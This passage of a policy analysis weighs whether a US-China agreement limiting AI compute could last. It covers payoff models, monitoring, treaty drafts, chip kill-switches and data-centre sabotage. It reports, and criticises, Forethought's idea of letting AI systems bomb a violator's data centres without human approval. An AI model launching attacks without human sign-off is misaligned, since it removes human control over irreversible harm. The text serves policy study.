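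If leaders believed this, their payoffs would differ from those of the Cold War missile race. A government that secretly builds forbidden missiles gains an advantage, but one that secretly trains an uncontrollable system endangers itself. The payoff from successful cheating (T) would then fall below the payoff from mutual restraint (C), and complying would be in a government's interest even without inspectors. Verification would still matter, since one government might be less worried than the other or trust its own engineers more. Baker and colleagues compare the possible effect of a serious AI accident to that of the Cuban missile crisis, after which the superpowers cooperated more. They still think states might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance.

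Some of the strongest warnings come from the companies that build the models. Industry leaders and members of Congress urged Trump to seek a safety framework at the September summit, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggests measuring systems by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

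Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. A compute threshold that counted only the first stage of training would create the same incentive.

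These proposals are between companies, and no government has to accept them. The companies also have a stake in them, because a leading company could gain from rules that held back its rivals, although the limits would affect its own strongest models first. Still, the people proposing them know more than most officials about what the models can do. They have not persuaded Trump. A few weeks before the September summit, he asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, and he has consistently dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

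### Why the leader might refuse

Trump stated the opposing view plainly after the September summit. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that thinks this way sees no gain from the limit, and Trump's words suggest he would not welcome inspectors either.

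This may not be a settled American position. Bessent has favoured modest voluntary guardrails, while others in the administration have resisted regulation. Trump told Fox News in November that both he and Xi wanted regulation, Mint reported, though that same week he rejected "any form of globalist regulation." The leading country's preference for racing also depends on how long its lead will last. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's report that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Trump administration is in roughly the same position as Dulles in 1955, who expected to outlast the other side.

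The fullest argument against any agreement comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is generally sceptical of arms control. They argue that American and Chinese aims for the world order are incompatible, that China favours AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat, and that verification would be almost impossible. They want the United States to deny China chips, tools, software and cloud access, and to go as fast as it can. (They disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of their account of the current state of play.)

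The claim that a follower wants to slow the leader is plausible, but it doesn't show that an agreement would fail. A follower's weakness gives it a reason to value the limit, as Japan's did in 1922. The danger for the leader is a limit set well above what China can reach in the next few years. China would then give up nothing for now, like Germany under the naval agreement of 1935, and only the leader would have to slow down.

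Dodge and Hochberg's prediction that China would cheat amounts to an argument that it would gain by cheating. They say that American courts would make American companies obey a limit, while the Communist Party could decide that Chinese companies need not. This difference is probably real, judging by the Pentagon's legal unit under Reagan. But their evidence about China comes mostly from trade agreements. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, which shows a willingness to use AI against other countries but not how China would behave under a limit. If cheating is the problem, better detection and a believable response would help, which is hard to reconcile with their view that no agreement could work.

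On verification, Dodge and Hochberg partly contradict themselves. They say that neither computing time nor model weights is suitable for inspections or ceilings, yet their policy requires officials to know where chips go and who rents them. They concede that the present controls leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. Leaks like these would also undermine a chip inventory. But inspectors under an agreement could enter Chinese data centres, which American export officials can't. Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they say that the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email. That is an argument against trying to limit particular uses, and one reason others propose limiting compute instead.

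### Does China want a limit?

Dodge and Hochberg assume that China wants AI arms control. Chinese officials have called for international cooperation on AI, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of this is a proposal to limit computing power. China's most specific demand in November was that the United States stop restricting Chinese access to chips.

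China has reason to dislike a ceiling proportional to the computing power each country has now, because it would make Chinese inferiority permanent. Japan refused to go on accepting a similar position under naval limits in 1934. Equal limits would require the United States to give up the lead that Trump says he intends to keep. Each government could therefore reject the other's preferred ratio because it saw no gain in it, even if both were worried about losing control of AI.

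It is harder to tell whether either government would overlook a violation. The AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, alongside tariffs, farm purchases and American access to China's rare earths, so an accusation about AI could endanger agreements that both sides value. There are already signs of caution. In November the American government was investigating Alice Huang, an executive in the AI chip trade whom it suspected of being a Chinese agent and of possibly smuggling chips. Trump said he did not raise the matter with Xi. But the United States issued its new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the Chinese government protested but still held the meeting.

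The American lead in chips makes the United States less willing to sign a limit. It would also make an American threat to answer a violation by racing more believable, since the government says it prefers to race. China has more to gain from a limit because it is behind, but its threat to race would be less believable. If the gap narrows, China's threat will become more believable and the American preference for a race will probably weaken.

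## What would make an AI compute agreement worth keeping

If the American lead shrinks, or an accident frightens both governments, they might agree to limit AI compute. The agreement would last only if both still wanted the limit while their companies kept buying chips. Several researchers have drafted terms for such an agreement, and one has modelled when the parties would stop thinking it worth keeping.

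### A pause between a leader and a follower

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published a proposal called Plan A in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan's scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, stop improving their best models in 2035, when the models match top human experts, and start again in 2040.

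*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models whether a pause like that could last five years between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop improving their models while safety research continues, but either can secretly break the promise. In the notation used earlier, each side's payoffs are T = 3.2, C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6.

These payoffs come from guesses about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 and full strategic control another 4, which the two sides share equally unless one cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if only one pauses and 40 percent if both race. Developing new models subtracts 0.8 from a side's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each side, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.

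With these payoffs, the fraction in the compliance condition is 0.7 / 2.2, or about 0.318. In Gan's model, the injured side always restarts its own development when it finds cheating, so monitoring deters cheating if it has at least a 32 percent chance of exposing a secret programme within the response window. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has a 12-month response window. Monitoring that takes an average of 31 months to expose a secret programme would then be just enough to deter cheating.

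Neither government will spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth to it, which is C minus R, or 1.5. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 provides monitoring that takes an average of 18 months to expose cheating. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating costs 0.86, so at first both governments gain from the agreement.

### Why the agreement runs out

The pause stops research, but companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts in month 24 therefore has 16 times as much computing power as one that starts on the first day, and does about four times as much research. The follower's models are no closer to the leader's in capability, but the follower could now catch up in 5.74 months.

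Deterring cheating within a shorter window takes more monitoring, which costs more. After month 18.9, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, so both governments would rather race. Sound verification would still be possible then, but neither government would pay for it.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. A two-month delay in restarting research would bring the end forward to month 10.9. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for an agreement at the assumed cost. So a narrower gap in chips would leave less time to respond to a violation.

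Gan acknowledges that most of the model's inputs are assumptions. No evidence supports the values assigned to survival and control or the cost of monitoring, which leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the 12 months that the follower has to respond to a secret advance by the leader. The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, although in Gan's simulation an overtaken leader still finishes first once it restarts. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast, but the shrinking window is a more robust result because it appears in every variation Gan tried that had a window at all.

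### If the injured side might not respond

Gan can treat the response as certain because the assumed payoffs make racing (1.0) better for the injured side than waiting (0.6). But governments have often found reasons not to respond. The last two columns of this table, which are not from Gan, extend the model to show how much doubt about a response the agreement could survive. If the injured side responds with probability q, detection has to reach 0.318 / q.

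| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Chance of detection if the parties buy all the monitoring they are willing to pay for | Lowest q that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 43% | 0.73 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 38% | 0.84 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 33% | 0.98 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 27% | none |

At the start, a party considering cheating is deterred only if it believes the other side would act on about two findings in three. A year and a half later, it must be almost certain of a response. If the probability it assigns to a response, q, stays at 0.8, the agreement fails around month 10 instead of month 18.9. Even on the first day, deterrence at that probability requires putting at risk about three-quarters of the agreement's value to each party.

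Cheaper monitoring can make up for some reluctance to respond to violations. If monitoring cost half as much, the parties could buy a 74 percent chance of detection at the start, and they could deter a cheat who put the chance of a response, q, at 0.43. But even perfect, free monitoring could not deter a cheat who put q below 0.32.

There is a second reason to doubt the response. The payoffs are based on a 40 percent risk of catastrophe from a race, but in the scenario used for the rest of the model, racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk. Gan finds that at that level the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing, so no amount of monitoring can deter violations. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where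 a race carries a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but the agreement is worth so little that the parties stop paying for monitoring almost immediately.

If the only penalty for cheating is a race, fear of AI helps an agreement only up to a point. Fear makes the limit more valuable, but a government that is frightened enough won't punish a cheater by racing too. The agreement would need another way to respond to cheating, or a danger so plain that neither side wanted to cheat.

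### Terms for a government that sees no gain

Gan's model assumes that racing is riskier and more expensive than pausing, and that a pause preserves each side's share of control, so every government in it sees some gain from the limit. Suppose instead that the leader thinks a race is no more dangerous than a pause, and expects to win 80 percent of the control by racing. Its payoff from racing is then 0.9 × 4.2 − 0.8, or about 3.0, compared with 2.5 from restraint. (This calculation isn't Gan's either.) Better inspections would not change that government's mind, but evidence about the danger of racing might.

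Treaty drafters can also try to make restraint worth more. Gan suggests that both countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. In the model, this makes the pause safer, raises C from 2.5 to 2.6, and keeps the agreement going until month 25.5. Inspectors would have to check a second programme, but the gain remains unless this raises the cost of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

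Plan A would share much more by requiring AI developers to publish how they train their models, so companies in other countries could catch up. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Washington would reject the plan for the same features that attract Beijing, and that Beijing would see a deal preserving the American lead as containment. The same conflict appears in Gan's numbers. If the leader would win 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from restraint, and the agreement lasts only until month 2.9.

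The best parallel for a shared benefit is the evacuation of the Rhineland around Cologne, which the Allies could withhold until Germany had met more of its obligations. Published algorithms can't be used this way because nobody can take them back. Access to new chips or a foreign market would work better, provided the government offering it intended to provide it. Iraq, for example, became less willing to comply once it doubted that disarming would end the sanctions.

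Daley proposes a less demanding agreement, in which the two governments would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor it, with no cap on how large a run could be. Each government could still race but would give up the chance to surprise the other. This might appeal even to a government that is ahead, because it reduces the cost of emergency reactions to a rival's sudden progress.

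The best parallel for an AI compute agreement is the notifications exchanged under New START, about six a day for ten years. They told each side what the other was doing with its missiles, and neither had to give up anything further to supply them. But Britain valued the information it expected from its 1935 naval agreement with Germany so much that it had little wish to check whether the information was true.

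Daley admits that reciprocal warning works only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. Suppose, using made-up values, that warning makes a race a little better for both sides, so that C is 1.3 and R is 1.0. If a secret training run would bring only a passing advantage worth 1.4, pq needs to reach just 0.25. If it would bring a decisive lead worth 3.2, as in Gan's model, pq needs to reach 0.86. A leader that hoped for such a lead would not sign, and a follower that hoped for one would be very hard to deter.

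Daley also warns that better monitoring could reduce the chance of agreement. An analyst with a good AI system might work out a laboratory's research schedule from harmless-looking compliance records. The laboratory's government would release less data for fear of this, so its rival would have more doubts and demand more access. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to confirm what the monitors collected and kept, but nobody has shown that this is possible against a determined state.

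### Terms for a government tempted to cheat

Inspections that happen automatically deter better than those a government has to request. Russia and the United States used nearly every visit New START allowed, while no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in 28 years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of an AI treaty, and it uses both kinds. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants a halt. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, must be in a declared building. These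 checks happen without any government having to accuse anyone.

The draft is much weaker on undeclared sites. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country also has a say in choosing the inspectors. Challenge inspections are much harder to block under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet no country has requested one. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by giving each side a fixed number of visits a year to places of its choice, with no reason required. The host would have to accept some spying, which is why the INF Treaty excluded "anytime, anywhere" visits.

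Plan A relies instead on developers publishing live logs of their research clusters' activity, which competitors and foreign governments could read. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that experts reading these logs would notice a violation much faster than an auditor who comes once a month and may not understand what the staff are showing. He estimates that large data centres hold about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress, and thinks a covert project using the rest would be too slow to win in the short term.

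A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a covert project can be worth running even if it does not win. China might sign an agreement, run a covert project anyway, and be content that the agreement had slowed the United States. If nobody punished the project, China would lose little by keeping it as insurance, so the other parties need a credible response even to a project with little chance of success.

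Short terms also reduce the temptation to cheat. In Gan's model, a secret programme is worthwhile only if it can catch up before the pause is due to end. If five months remain and catching up takes 5.74 months, cheating gains nothing, even without inspectors. The two governments could therefore agree on a series of short pauses. Inspectors would have to establish at each renewal that nobody had already started a secret programme, because it could continue from one pause into the next.

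Each renewal would also give countries a chance to leave or make demands. New START is the closest parallel, and it is discouraging because its expiry date let both governments drop the limits without breaking them. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues instead has no end date, and a country that wants to leave must first give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its AI chips. The US Senate seems unlikely to accept that. The agreement's review conferences would be held every three years, which is also too slow if the response window shrinks as fast as Gan assumes. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the training limits immediately, but after 30 days the United States or China could block the change.

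The window shrinks because the number of chips grows, so the parties could limit the chips instead. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* proposes to stop building chip factories and data centres and let models improve slowly through better methods. Scher and colleagues note that if the existing chips and factories were gone, a country might need ten years or more to break out. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

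The SALT I freeze on launchers did not stop the development of better missiles. A freeze on chips would likewise not stop the development of better training methods, which Forethought concedes leak to covert projects more easily than hardware does. China would probably object to a freeze now, as it would to any limit that preserved the American lead.

### Terms for a government that would rather not respond

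A government that might find it convenient to overlook a violation could bind itself beforehand. The best example is the escape clause in the London naval treaty of 1936, which Britain, France and the United States used against Japan without having to prove anything. They responded in proportion to the suspected offence, with larger battleships. An AI agreement could similarly allow the injured side a fixed amount of extra training as soon as inspectors reported a violation or the other side shut them out.

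A mild response is more credible but deters less. In Gan's model, a cheat's payoff is 1.0 if the response is a race. If a milder response raised that payoff to 2.0, the chance of detection would have to be at least 58 percent, but the parties would choose verification that gives only 49 percent. Mild responses therefore suit small violations, which gain the cheat less. A published list of penalties also lets a government know the penalty for each violation in advance. Gan assumes that findings are always true, but a mistaken accusation, like the American one about the *Yinhe*, might trigger an automatic response.

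Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the accuser is not satisfied, the matter goes to the Executive Council, which can call for sanctions or order the country to give up hardware. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, the kind of veto Baruch wanted to abolish in 1946.

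The draft then lets any party act alone if there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. That party may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or bomb the data centre. It should normally try sanctions first, and it must say publicly what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

I doubt that a nuclear power would keep that promise after an attack on its territory, so the threat is least believable against the two countries that matter most. The draft has little between a council that the accused can block and measures that could start a war. Daley suggests adding intermediate responses, such as more inspections and suspending access to each other's markets, on terms the parties settle in advance. Trade sanctions hurt both sides, but a government could impose them without risking a war.

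Limits built into the chips could make a response easier still. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under Plan A, each country's chips would run only while its rival kept sending a code. If licences lapsed every month unless inspectors renewed them, a reluctant government could punish a violation without doing anything, and would need to act only if it wanted to excuse the violation.

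The best parallel for an AI compute agreement is the rule on ballast tanks in oil tankers, which port officials could enforce with little trouble. But a ship without the right tanks could not be used as a weapon against the country that built it, whereas a rival able to switch off a country's AI chips could do so in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, much as France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr over reparations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill-switches among the controls that governments would need at data centres, but a country planning to cheat would try to disable them first.

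Plan A has a cruder method for use if the deal collapses. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, where the rival could seize or destroy them without attacking the owner's home territory. Kokotajlo calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to return both sides to roughly where they stood before the deal, because they would otherwise resume the race with far more chips. Allied troops in the Rhineland gave the victors a similar hold over Germany after 1919, but Germany had no such hold over them.

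Forethought's main objection is that the injured side might not want to use this power. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first, knowing that the other would strike back. Here the injured side has to strike first and lose its own data centres in return. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and race. Under Plan A both countries also keep some older chips in storage, most of them American. Forethought calculates that mutual destruction would cut China's computing power from about half of America's to about a tenth. China's payoff from responding would be lower than its payoff from acquiescing, unless its leaders were convinced that a race would end in disaster.

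Forethought's tentative solution is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. That would make q close to 1, but it would conflict with Trump and Xi's reported agreement in Shenzhen that people should be involved in starting any major military operation. A false alarm could also destroy much of the world economy.

### Countries outside the agreement

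An agreement between two governments is worth less to both if a third can overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. Under the agreement they propose, members would deny AI chips to countries that stayed out, and sanction or sabotage any that tried to build superintelligence.

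Iraq in the 1990s is the best parallel. Outside pressure kept an unwilling government disarmed, and it could also keep a country that depends on imported chips within compute limits. The countries applying the pressure would have to stay united, which the Security Council did for only a few years, and a permanent member could veto any UN action against itself or an ally. Taiwan poses a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest treating it as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it accepts international inspectors through an arrangement with the United States.

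Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would use sabotage without a treaty. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If governments expected this too, they would see less value in racing and more in a negotiated limit. But states that sabotage each other's data centres would also have good reason to hide their own, which would make the limit harder to check.

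### Where the old cases stop helping

Governments had years to respond to past violations. In 1925 the Allies could take five months just to list Germany's violations, and the United States could spend six years getting rid of the Krasnoyarsk radar. After two years of Gan's pause, a government harmed by a violation would have less than six months to detect it, agree on what it was and respond.

An AI compute agreement might leave far less time to respond. Forethought expects computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under Plan A, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much compute speeds up AI research, it calculates that a burst of automated research that would once have taken a year could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. No government described so far has responded to anything that quickly. Daley adds that finding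 a forbidden training run after somebody has copied the model is too late to count as a warning. The response would have to start during the run, which favours licences that expire unless renewed over waiting for a council to meet.

The old cases also differ in that a late response could still help. A country that discovered a rival's extra battleships could build more of its own, and no single ship decided the balance. If a lead in AI were decisive, a late response might not restore the balance. Gan finds that when two equal rivals pause and any lead is decisive, no amount of monitoring deters cheating. If a cheat instead needs a year's worth of progress to win, the agreement can last until month 12.4.

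Finally, private companies own most AI chips, whereas governments owned the missiles and warships that earlier agreements limited. A company could break the limit without its government's knowledge, and the other side would have to decide whether the government had acted in bad faith or failed to control the company. The same question divided the Allies over Germany in 1920. Companies can also lobby against a response to a violation if it would lose them customers. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for making companies comply, but the same law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection.

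But private ownership may have one advantage, as it did with the tankers. A government that would never bomb a Chinese or American data centre might well shut a company out of its market for refusing an inspection. That would give the company a reason to comply, whatever its own government thought of the treaty.
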